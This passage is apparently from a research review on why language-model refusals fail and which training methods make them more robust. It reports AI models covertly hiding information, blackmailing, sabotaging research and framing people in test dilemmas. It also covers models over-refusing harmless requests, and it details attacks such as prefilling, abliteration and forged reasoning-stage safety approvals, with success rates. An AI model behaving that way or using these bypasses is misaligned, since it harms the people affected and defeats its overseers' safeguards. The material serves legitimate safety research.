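| 25-token span inside a refusal | 76.6% | 18.4% | 2.7% |
| 100-token span inside a refusal | 85.8% | 34.3% | 5.9% |
| 25-token opening | 75.3% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| 100-token opening | 84.3% | 20.9% | 21.2% |

Training on openings partly protected against spans inserted later. Training on inserted spans protected Llama 2 against openings almost as well as training on openings did. It was less effective on Gemma 2 9B, where 13.8% of 25-token openings succeeded, compared with 7.1% after training on openings. Neither method worked well against openings of 100 tokens, twice the length used in training. The models seem to have learned more than a response to one position, but not a general rule to stop whenever the text becomes harmful.

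Lyu and colleagues also tried PAIR and TAP, two semantic attacks based on repeated rewriting. Out of 200 requests, PAIR's successes fell from 15 to two (7.5% to 1.0%) and TAP's from 11 to two (5.5% to 1.0%). The original Llama 2 already resisted both attacks well, so there was little room for improvement. The comparison was also with the original model, not with the copy trained on ordinary refusals, so additional safety examples of any kind might have had the same effect.

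### Does learning to recover help against semantic attacks?

A stronger test needs a model on which semantic attacks usually succeed. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained such a model from the base version of Llama 3 70B. They had noticed that refusals in safety data almost always come at the start of an answer. Of 800 jailbreak prompts, the official chat version refused 441 within the first five tokens and only two later.

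Their method has two parts. One is much like Qi and colleagues' recovery training, with a refusal after a harmful beginning of random length. The other trains the model to produce the word "sorry" at every position of a harmful answer:

$$L = -\ln P(a \mid x, h_{<k}) - \sum_{t} \ln P(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

A harmful answer of 300 tokens therefore lets the model practise switching to a refusal 300 times, while the first part alone lets it practise once. The table shows the attack success rates, which Yuan and colleagues determined by reading the answers.

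| Attack | Ordinary refusals | Harmful beginnings only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request hidden in code | 86.0% | 88.0% | 21.5% |
| Repeated rewriting | 76.0% | 78.0% | 24.0% |
| Public jailbreak prompt | 41.0% | 35.5% | 1.5% |
| Cipher role play | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Chat markers removed | 95.0% | 25.0% | 4.0% |
| Prompts evolved by a search program | 74.0% | 36.0% | 2.0% |

Removing the chat markers is the most clearly structural attack here, since it makes the model continue a document instead of answering a user. Training on harmful beginnings cut the attack's success rate by 70 percentage points. The same training helped against the cipher role play but did nothing against code or repeated rewriting, the two most successful semantic attacks.

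Adding the second part of the training cut the success rate of the code and rewriting attacks to less than a third of its former level, even though neither part used disguised requests. A model that can refuse at any point doesn't have to recognise the harm before it starts answering. This matters particularly for the code attack, because the request may look innocent until the model begins to fill in the answer.

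This pattern only partly fits the activation measurements. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal in Llama 3.1 8B returned strongly while the model answered a rewritten request, but only weakly for code. If recovery depended mainly on that signal, training on harmful beginnings should have helped more against rewriting than against code. It helped against neither, and the full method left the two attacks with similar success rates. The measurements and the training used different models, but the comparison suggests that a model can have a strong harm signal while answering and still need a lot of training before that signal leads it to refuse.

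The full method barely affected scores on mathematics, general knowledge and everyday instructions. Those tests contain few requests that sound dangerous but aren't, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from greater caution overall.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) deal with that objection in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, a study of models that reason before answering. They used reinforcement learning, and for half of the safety prompts they began the model's reasoning with up to 500 words of unsafe reasoning from another model. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to abandon that reasoning to score well. For harmless requests, they supplied overcautious reasoning that the model had to override.

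The comparison model was trained on the same prompts with the same kind of reinforcement learning, but without the supplied reasoning. For a version of Llama 8B, when an attacker supplied unsafe reasoning, the comparison model answered safely 79.2% of the time and the new model 98.7%. The new model also did better against attacks that were absent from training and changed only the prompt. Safe answers rose from 63.1% to 84.8% for one form of code disguise, from 61.2% to 84.0% for requests rewritten and placed in harmless scenarios, and from 71.0% to 88.1% for optimised suffixes.

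The score for helpful answers to harmless but dangerous-sounding requests also rose, from 78.0% to 91.9%, so blanket refusal can't explain this result. The flaw in the supplied reasoning also mattered. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe reasoning instead, the model became less safe than one trained with no supplied reasoning, apparently because it could earn the reward by continuing the safe reasoning without correcting anything.

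This is the clearest evidence that training against a structural attack can protect against semantic ones. The protection probably carries over because a disguised request misleads the model's own reasoning in much the same way as the supplied text did, so the model has the same mistake to correct. But about 15% of the code and rewriting attacks still succeeded, compared with just over 1% of the attacks that resembled those used in training.

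An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports such a test on a model trained to draft an answer and check it before replying. Adding a prefill to plain requests and several semantic attacks lowered the model's safety by only 3.68% on average, though the drop was larger for rewritten requests.

### Training aimed at the prompt

Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, starts from the other side. It aims to make a model refuse whenever either its harm signal or its refusal signal is active. For a harmful request, the main part of the loss is

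$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Each $p$ is the cosine similarity between the model's activation and one of the two directions, and $m$ is a target level. If $m$ were 0.3, a harmful request with a harm similarity of 0.4 and a refusal similarity of 0.1 would have a loss of 0.2, because only the refusal similarity is below the target. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive similarity. The same terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer, and further terms train ordinary refusals and keep answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

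The formula only adds two shortfalls, although Chua and colleagues call this coupling. It raises both signals on harmful requests but doesn't directly make one depend on the other, so any link has to develop indirectly during training.

The average success rate of four semantic attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen2.5 7B. The table compares the Llama results with those for ordinary refusal training on the same data.

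| Test on Llama 3.1 8B | Original | Ordinary refusals | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Request hidden in code | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| Harmless requests refused, CoCoNot | 7.4% | 27.5% | 8.1% |

Training on ordinary refusals alone accounts for most of the protection on Llama. It lowered the average attack success rate to 15.7%, but also made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests. HARC's advantage is clearer on harmless requests, where it refused fewer than the original model on XSTest and about as many on CoCoNot.

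Neither kind of training gave much protection against code requests. HARC strengthens two signals that are already present, and code requests produced little of either. This limits how far protection carries over, even among semantic attacks.

None of these four attacks interferes with how the model generates its answer, and Chua and colleagues limit the attacker to writing prompts. HARC might help against prefilling, since it also trains the model on the start of the answer, but this hasn't been shown. Chua and colleagues also tested an attacker who can retrain the model, and about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo the protection.

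The results for ordinary refusals contrast with Lyu and colleagues' experiment. Training on such refusals made Llama 3.1 far more resistant to persuasion and rewriting, but 25-token prefills still succeeded three-quarters of the time against a copy of Llama 2 with similar training. The models and their training data also differed, which could explain the contrast.

In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) report results for both kinds of attack on the same models. They described an honest and kind fictional character and had a large model answer personality and values questionnaires as that character. They turned many of the questions into everyday situations and added 240 refusals in the character's voice. A comparison set of about the same size contained ordinary conversations and 240 plain refusals. Neither set included prefilled answers.

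Qwen3 4B already had safety training. Further training on the plain refusals cut the success rate of one collection of jailbreak prompts from 27.2% to 3.2%, but it raised the average success rate of prefilling from 2.0% to 6.7%, with an increase on all three sets of requests. Training on the character reduced the jailbreak prompts' success rate less, to 10.5%, but left prefilling almost unchanged at 1.9%.

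Resistance to the two kinds of attack also differed in the base version of Qwen2.5 3B. Prefilling succeeded 41.3% of the time after training on plain refusals and 19.6% after training on the character. The same jailbreak prompts succeeded slightly more often after training on the character, at 41.6% compared with 38.2%. If one weakness explained both kinds of attack, the two rates should have risen or fallen together.

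Resistance to the two kinds of attack did improve together in some models. In Gemma 2 2B, prefilling succeeded 23.3% of the time after training on the character, compared with 65.1% after training on plain refusals, and the jailbreak prompts succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.0%. But in the chat version of Qwen2.5 3B, training on the character made prefilling more successful than it had been before any extra training. Pang and colleagues used a single opening that agreed to help without naming the subject. This is a weak form of prefilling, so all of these rates probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

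### Defences against attacks they were not built for

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, and the guarantee can make plain why protection doesn't carry over. SmoothLLM, the character-scrambling defence in Pratap and colleagues' audit, makes $N$ randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers. If each copy disables the attack with probability $q$, the defence succeeds with probability

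$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} q^t (1-q)^{N-t}$$

An optimised suffix is fragile, so $q$ might be 0.8, and a vote over nine copies would stop the attack 98% of the time. A fluent story still works with a few misspellings, and if $q$ were 0.1, the same vote would stop it less than 0.1% of the time. Voting helps only when scrambling a single copy usually stops the attack, which is unlikely for a semantic attack.

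Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, and several defences are designed to resist this. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests such defences against prefilling and abliteration, which means editing a model's weights to remove its refusal direction. Attack success rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. Both attacks are simpler than retraining, and neither changes the request.

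In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison, covering seven defences, eight models and five attacks. Four of the attacks were forms of abliteration and the fifth was prefilling. A classifier scored how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Defence | Harm after standard abliteration | Harm after prefilling |
|---|---|---|
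| None | 0.801 | 0.101 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.302 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.528 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.608 | 0.002 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.022 |

ART and ReFAT train a model to keep refusing after it loses its refusal direction, but both left this model more vulnerable to prefilling than it was with no defence. Such training may make refusal depend even more on the opening words of the response, which prefilling replaces. Latent adversarial training, which nearly eliminated successful top-k sampling attacks in Lin and colleagues' experiment, also stopped prefilling attacks on this model but gave limited protection against abliteration.

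INSEP, Brugere and colleagues' own method, did well against both abliteration and prefilling. It makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the refusal direction, so an attacker has less to remove. But its loss also includes a term that trains the model to refuse after an agreeable opening, based on Qi and colleagues' recovery training, so its resistance to prefilling isn't evidence that protecting against abliteration also protects against prefilling. The comparison includes no semantic attacks.

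A model can also have a low harm score because it has stopped being useful. On Llama 3.2 1B, latent adversarial training brought the harm score down to 0.003, but the model then refused 86% of harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues therefore combine harm with measures of coherence, directness and wrongful refusal. On that combined score, every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least two of the eight models.

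## Do models that reason, or are taught reasons, refuse more reliably?

Most safety training gives a model examples of requests to refuse, but not the rule behind the refusals. The model may then learn the wrong rule, such as one based on particular words, and it has to apply whatever it learned within the first few words of its answer. To address both problems, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) proposed teaching a model the text of the safety policy and having it reason about that policy before it answers.

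OpenAI started with a reasoning model, one that writes out its thinking before its answer, and trained it to be helpful without using any safety data. It then gave the model safety-related prompts and the relevant part of the policy, and had it write reasoning that referred to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model with access to the policy filtered out the poor examples. OpenAI deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, so the model had to learn to recall the policy unaided. A final round of reinforcement learning used the same reward model. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, a written policy affects only how people or models label the answers, and is never shown to the model being trained.

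In OpenAI's main example, a user sent its o1 model a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and told it not to print the decoded text. The model decoded the request in its reasoning, identified that the user wanted to avoid the police, recalled the policy on helping with crime, and refused. The models in the cipher experiment by Li, Sovrano and colleagues often failed to do this until they had to write out the request in plain English.

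OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests, and that its safety training carried over well to unfamiliar situations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training. Two early versions of o1 still answered most harmful requests phrased in the past tense.

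### What smaller models learn from a policy

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested the method on six small chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Seven reasoning models acted as teachers and generated reasoning and answers from a safety policy. The small models were trained on this output but were not given the policy.

Larger teachers didn't always produce safer students, even though they gave safer answers themselves. The 14-billion-parameter student also lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests after learning from a weak teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

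The student models learned to reason in their teachers' style but still gave some harmful answers, often inconsistently. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each request, more than half were safe for many of the requests that had received a harmful answer on a single try.

They then compared each trained student's predictions with those of its original version, using the KL divergence averaged over all the tokens of a prompt and answer. The average was lower for harmful answers, meaning the two versions' predictions were closer. Their activations at the last token were also more alike after a harmful answer.

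Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose among the eight answers. Picking the one whose activations least resembled the original model's cut attack success by an average of 28.2% to 35.4% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores on mathematics by 7.6% and on general knowledge by 11.4%. Picking at random changed attack success by less than 3%. Picking the answer with the highest score on one measure of the model's confidence made attacks 46% to 87% more successful, so the students were apparently more confident when they gave harmful answers.

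Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the harmful answers come from the original model. That is plausible, but the original model would rarely write a long passage of policy reasoning, so answers with more of that reasoning will be less like the original model's, wherever their content comes from. The same model filtered the training examples and scored the answers, so the students may have learned to write answers that it scores highly.

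### Is the safeguard in the reasoning or in the answer?

When a model reasons first, it can stop a harmful request either in the reasoning or in the final answer. If $C$ means that the reasoning approves the request and $R$ means that it rejects it, then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = P(C \mid x)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, C) + P(R \mid x)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, R)$$

Suppose a model wrongly approves 2% of harmful requests in its reasoning, then answers harmfully 90% of the time after approving and 0.1% of the time after rejecting. It gives harmful answers to about 1.9% of the requests. An attacker who can force an approval raises this to 90%. A second safeguard that cut the rate of harmful answers after an approval to 20% would also cut the attack's success rate to 20%.

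In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek and colleagues forced text into the reasoning stage of several open models. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, this attack succeeded on only 25% of requests, even with 115 tries per request, because the model usually explained briefly why it couldn't help and then refused. When they bypassed the reasoning and supplied the start of the final answer instead, the attack succeeded on at least 99% of requests.

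Bypassing the reasoning also moved the forced text to the final answer, so that test changed two things at once. A more revealing test by Struppek and colleagues kept the reasoning stage but began it with text that imitated the model's own safety check and approved the request. This succeeded on 92.2% of requests with only five tries each. GPT-OSS therefore depends heavily on the conclusion of its reasoning, and its final answer adds little protection when that conclusion is wrong.

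Skipping the reasoning also lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy in mathematics by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the forced text, while the imitation safety check lowered it by only 4.8 points. Skipping the reasoning may therefore be less useful to an attacker whose request needs careful reasoning, but many harmful requests need little more than recall.

After a successful attack, several other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7, wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks, which makes sense for open models because anyone who runs one can read its reasoning. A service that hid the reasoning would have withheld the harmful text in those cases.

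These late refusals resemble those Zhang and colleagues obtained by starting a new assistant turn in the middle of a harmful answer. The marker that ends the reasoning may have a similar effect, because it also marks the start of a reply. If so, the final refusal could be the ordinary shallow kind, preceded by harmful reasoning.

### The decision matters more than the assessment

*ShallowDefend* separates the parts of this process more clearly. Its model writes an assessment and a one-word decision before its reply. Each training conversation was designed to be either harmful or harmless, so a simple rule could reward the right decision without a judge. The table shows how this version of the method affected two models. The safety figures are averages over five sets of attacks, in which each attack spans several messages.

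| Model | Version | Safe replies to attacks | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Told to assess and decide | 66.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained to assess and decide | 90.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Told to assess and decide | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained to assess and decide | 93.4% | 26.4% |

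Telling the models to reason about safety helped, but training them to do it helped much more. Some of the improvement probably comes from greater caution, since the trained models refused two to four times as many harmless requests as the originals.

The researchers also trained versions of Llama, each without one of the steps. Without the decision, safety fell on every set of attacks, and on human-written attacks it fell below that of the original model. Without the assessment, safety fell much less, and the main effect was that the model refused more harmless requests. In this model, reasoning about the user's intentions mostly helped it tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while writing down a decision did more to stop harmful answers.

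They then overwrote the decision. Forcing a decision to refuse made even the untrained models completely safe on 104 test attacks, because they followed the stated decision. Forcing a decision to comply made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones stayed far safer, and one trained Llama was about as safe as it was without the forced decision. The trained models were safer than the KL measurements would suggest, since the two models' predictions converged after the decision.

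The protection still weakens when the model is given the start of a harmful reply. When the researchers forced a decision to refuse and then added the first tokens of a harmful reply, the untrained models lost most of their safety after a few tokens. The trained Llama lost its safety gradually, and the trained Qwen3 was hardly safer than the untrained version once the harmful opening was long enough. This weakness matters less against the attackers the method was designed for, who can write only the user's messages.

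### Can reasoning make a model easier to jailbreak?

Reasoning can also lead a model towards a harmful answer. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026), first released in August 2025, compared models with and without reasoning on four kinds of jailbreak. The fairest comparisons use the Qwen3 models, which let the user switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Reasoning made the attack more successful in 29 of 32 comparisons. On Qwen3 8B, it raised the success rate from 22.9% to 40.2% for prompts evolved by a search program, and from 0.8% to 9.2% for optimised suffixes. The rates for the evolved prompts are almost identical on the study's two sets of requests, so some of the 32 comparisons may be duplicates.

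Yang's other open-model comparisons are less informative because they pair different models. A reasoning version of Llama 8B was far easier to jailbreak than an ordinary Llama 3 8B, but differences in their training could explain the gap on their own.

In many of the successful attacks, the model described the request as illegal or unethical in its reasoning, then justified answering as educational. This looks like the failures under persuasion and role play, where a model detects harm and helps anyway. But Yang's judges seem to have scored the reasoning along with the answer, so some attacks counted as successes may be like the cases Struppek and colleagues found, in which the model produced harmful reasoning and then refused.

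Yang also tried starting the reasoning with a statement that the model would first check whether the request was safe. This cut the success rate of the evolved prompts from 40.2% to zero on Qwen3 8B and from 70.8% to 5.0% on Qwen3 4B. It made almost no difference on the smallest, 0.6-billion-parameter model (97.1% and 97.0% on the same requests). A model's reasoning therefore tends to continue the way it starts, much as its answers do. This helps developers who control the first words of the reasoning, but it makes jailbreaks easier when users control them.

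These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because the Qwen3 comparison measures the effect of switching reasoning on, while deliberative alignment also teaches a model what to reason about. A model that can construct a good argument will not necessarily use that ability to argue for refusing.

Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, report a defence that sounds like another form of reasoning, but the model doesn't write out any thoughts. A small classifier reads the model's activations and sorts requests into harmful, harmless and uncertain. The system refuses the harmful ones and sends the harmless ones to a copy of the model with the recovery training that Qi and colleagues developed. For uncertain requests, the software compares the next-token predictions of the original and the copy. If they are similar, it mixes them:

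$$P(y) = (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{original}}(y) + \lambda\,P_{\text{copy}}(y)$$

If they differ too much, it uses the copy's most likely token instead.

On Llama 3 8B, a 20-token prefill succeeded 78.8% of the time without SafeThinker and 5.5% with it. Sending every request to the copy alone cut the rate to 0.6%, so recovery training accounts for the protection against prefilling, and the rest of the system slightly weakened it. The rest of the system did help against semantic attacks: nested fictional scenes succeeded 6.6% of the time against the copy alone and never against the full system. These results are good evidence for combining defences, but little evidence on whether written reasoning makes refusal more reliable.

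### Teaching principles instead of examples

OpenAI and Anthropic have also taught models principles to prevent misbehaviour that no user requested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training two reasoning models to consider a general policy against scheming before they act. The models' rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the people they work for, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. A few serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

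In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared principles with examples more directly. They tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The tests measure whether a model takes such actions, and they contain no jailbreaks.

The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of further training. The training answers contained explanations addressed to the reader, and the model's separate reasoning stage was switched off.

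| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second and third rows are the most useful to compare. In both sets the AI behaved well in situations close to the test, and the main difference was how fully it explained its choice. Good behaviour alone barely helped, so the explanations seem to have mattered much more than the actions.

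The advice data was also much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to give advice. Claude wrote each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour was 19%, so practice at discussing ethical problems wasn't enough unless the answers were good.

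Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated alignment assessment on the models. The model trained on advice did best, while the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test did worse, even with explanations. Training on material close to the test had apparently raised the test score more than it had improved the model's overall alignment.

In a separate experiment, a base model was trained on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and then given ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a further experiment, the benefit of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

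Their explanation is that Claude's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chats and didn't cover a model acting on its own, so in those situations the model drew on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This resembles the account of role play in which a prompt leads the model to write as a different speaker. The documents and stories may work by changing the model's predictions of how any AI will behave, including one it wasn't specifically trained to portray.

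Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak. They don't suggest that principles can replace this training.

### Broader refusal or a longer pattern?

Training on advice changed how Claude acted in situations with a different format, decision-maker and set of choices, so the model learned more than a stock phrase. But it may have learned only a longer, more general pattern. In one example, the trained model listed its options, compared each with its principles, and chose to accept being shut down. A model could follow that routine whenever it recognises an ethical dilemma and still answer a harmful request that looks like a chemistry question.

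In another Anthropic study, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of how they should behave, before training them on examples. Two models could then receive identical training on examples and end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. This result is harder to explain as a routine copied from examples, because the documents evidently affected what the models learned from the same examples.

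Knowing a specification is still different from acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the study's fictional dilemmas.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey's team, which studies Claude's internal workings, had recently investigated cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems. Success on a set of fictional dilemmas evidently hadn't ruled out serious misbehaviour elsewhere.

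In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found better generalisation on a narrower question. They had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Both findings can be true, because a new benchmark for a known problem is much closer to the training than a situation nobody anticipated.

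Written reasoning may also become a less dependable safeguard. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Deliberative alignment and the assess-and-decide method both rely on written reasoning to guide the answer. If a model can decide without it, the policy it recites may have less influence on its answer.

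The closest test of whether teaching a model principles helps it resist jailbreaks comes from Pang and colleagues, who trained models on an honest and kind character and got mixed results. The training gave the models a character to imitate but few explicit reasons, so it doesn't show how a model trained on ethical advice or a constitution would respond to a prefilled answer or a disguised request.

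## Does a successful jailbreak show that a model lacks values?

Training on ethical advice almost eliminated Claude Sonnet 4's misbehavior in fictional dilemmas. If the same model then wrote working malware because someone had supplied the first ten words of its answer, that would not necessarily show that it never had any values. It would depend on what a value is for a model, and on how often a model that had one would fail in the same way.

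### What would count as a value?

Having moral values may require beliefs, desires, intentions or self-awareness, which current language models may lack. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) mentions this possibility but sets it aside and discusses only how models behave. The value hypothesis is also about behaviour, so a model could satisfy it without being conscious. It requires the model to keep refusing when a request is reworded and to resume refusing after a lapse. A further test is whether the model changes its answer when given good reasons but not when merely pressured.

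All of these come in degrees, and openness to reasons has a drawback, because a model that considers reasons it can't check will sometimes be persuaded by false ones. A model that ignored every reason could not be persuaded this way, but it would also refuse a nurse who needs to know which dose is fatal.

How much a jailbreak counts against values therefore depends on how likely it would be to succeed if the model had them. Let $V$ mean that the model has the value, $N$ that it has only an output pattern, and $J$ that the jailbreak succeeds. Bayes' rule then gives

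$$\frac{P(V \mid J)}{P(N \mid J)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(J \mid V)}{P(J \mid N)}$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to have the value or only an output pattern, and two attacks each work on 90% of models with only the pattern. One attack is a convincing lie that would also fool 60% of models with the value, so its success lowers the odds that the model has the value only to 2 to 3. The other is simple praise, which would sway 5% of models with the value, so its success lowers the odds to 1 to 18. Much of the disagreement about jailbreaks and values is about $P(J \mid V)$, the probability that an attack succeeds on a model that has the value.

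### The case that refusal is only a pattern

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples, with no preference training. People judged its answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

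Only 13 of the examples involved harmful or offensive requests. The resulting model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the malice was implicit. A model that had learned to spot only obviously bad requests would fail in the same way, though ten prompts are too few to establish a pattern.

The hypothesis supports the pattern view less than it first appears to. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) notes that such studies show superficial methods can achieve some alignment, but not how superficial alignment is in general. The hypothesis is also about knowledge, not motives. Thirteen examples can't teach a model what harm is, so this model must have learned that in pretraining, but that doesn't show whether it reliably acts on the knowledge.

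*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* makes the related argument that reinforcement learning only redistributes probability among things a model can already do, so safety training only makes the model more likely to refuse in ways it already could. This argument doesn't settle whether the new probabilities carry over to unfamiliar situations, which is what the two sides disagree about.

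Like Wei and colleagues, Millière starts from conflicts between a model's aims, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. The philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished duties that carry some weight, such as keeping a promise, from what a person ought to do all things considered, which may be to break the promise to prevent a serious accident. People can work out what they ought to do by deliberating, but Millière argues that training gives a model only separate dispositions, and that whichever one the prompt activates most strongly determines the response.

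According to Millière, real deliberation would require a model to detect conflicts between norms, judge how much each matters in the case at hand, resolve the conflict in a principled way, and then act on the result. He gives examples in which the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 failed at the last step. Its reasoning included a safety concern, but it still supplied the harmful content.

One objection is that the model hasn't noticed that the user's story is absurd. Millière replies that some successful stories are plausible. A student may really need practice for a debate, and helping the student would still conflict with refusing to write hateful material. He adds that models can usually recognize an absurd story when asked directly.

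Another objection is that people also fall for such tricks. Millière answers that this happens mainly when stress, hurry or distraction keeps them from deliberating, and that highly trained officials are very hard to manipulate. This is plausible, but he doesn't compare people and models on the same attacks, and his examples from R1 don't show how often the model resisted.

Millière also considers OpenAI's deliberative alignment promising, although he notes that 28% of attacks still succeeded against o1 in a test of one benchmark's most effective jailbreaks. If training can improve deliberation, its absence is a fault in how developers trained particular models, not a limit on what language models can learn. Some values may not require deliberation. An honest person doesn't usually weigh the arguments before declining to steal a wallet. Millière's argument is therefore stronger against the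 claim that models respond well to reasons than against the claim that they could have a stable aversion to harm.

### Are forced words the model's own?

Prefilling seems to excuse the model for the opening of its response, because the attacker wrote it. Similarly, if someone grabs a person's hand and makes it sign a confession, the signature is not evidence about the person's honesty. But after a 25-token opening, the model may write several hundred harmful tokens itself, and the excuse doesn't cover those.

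Models process text differently depending on whether they wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is near zero when one next token is almost certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. Five chat models each read their own answers to 20 prompts and the other four models' answers to the same prompts. Every model's predictions had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference, so the effect seems to come from later training.

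Models can also report on the difference, to some extent. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put words into Claude's answer and asked whether it had meant them. Claude usually replied that they were an accident. When the researchers also inserted the matching concept into Claude's activations preceding those words, it replied that they were intentional. Its reply therefore depended partly on what it had represented beforehand, as a real report of intention should.

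The results are much less reassuring when the supplied words are harmful. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, prefilled harmful answers in ten open models, then asked "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had meant an average of 25.3% of the answers. Qwen3-14B was best at telling prefilled answers from ordinary ones, saying it had meant 12.7% of the prefilled answers and about 87% of the ordinary ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little or no ability to tell them apart.

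Much of the models' ability to disown prefilled answers came from refusal rather than from memory of who had written what. Removing the refusal direction from six models nearly eliminated the difference in how they treated prefilled and ordinary answers, though removing random directions also reduced it in some of them. Two of the Qwen models disowned harmful prefills but treated harmless ones like their own text. When asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the answer, the same models almost always answered no.

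For some models, then, "I didn't mean that" is closer to a late refusal than to a memory of what the model intended. It is still a kind of correction, so it is slight evidence that the model holds a value, but it comes only after the model has finished the harmful answer and a user has asked about it.

The excuse that a model was forced to speak is weakest for the text it writes after the supplied opening. Kwon found that such an opening pushes base and chat models in much the same way, so a chat model with some aversion to harm could still be strongly pulled to continue. But the pull can be resisted, because recovery training greatly reduces it. A model that continues for hundreds of tokens has therefore not learned to correct itself, though it might still meet the other criteria. Recovery is harder to interpret, since a model might have learned it as another pattern.

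### Can a deceived model have good values?

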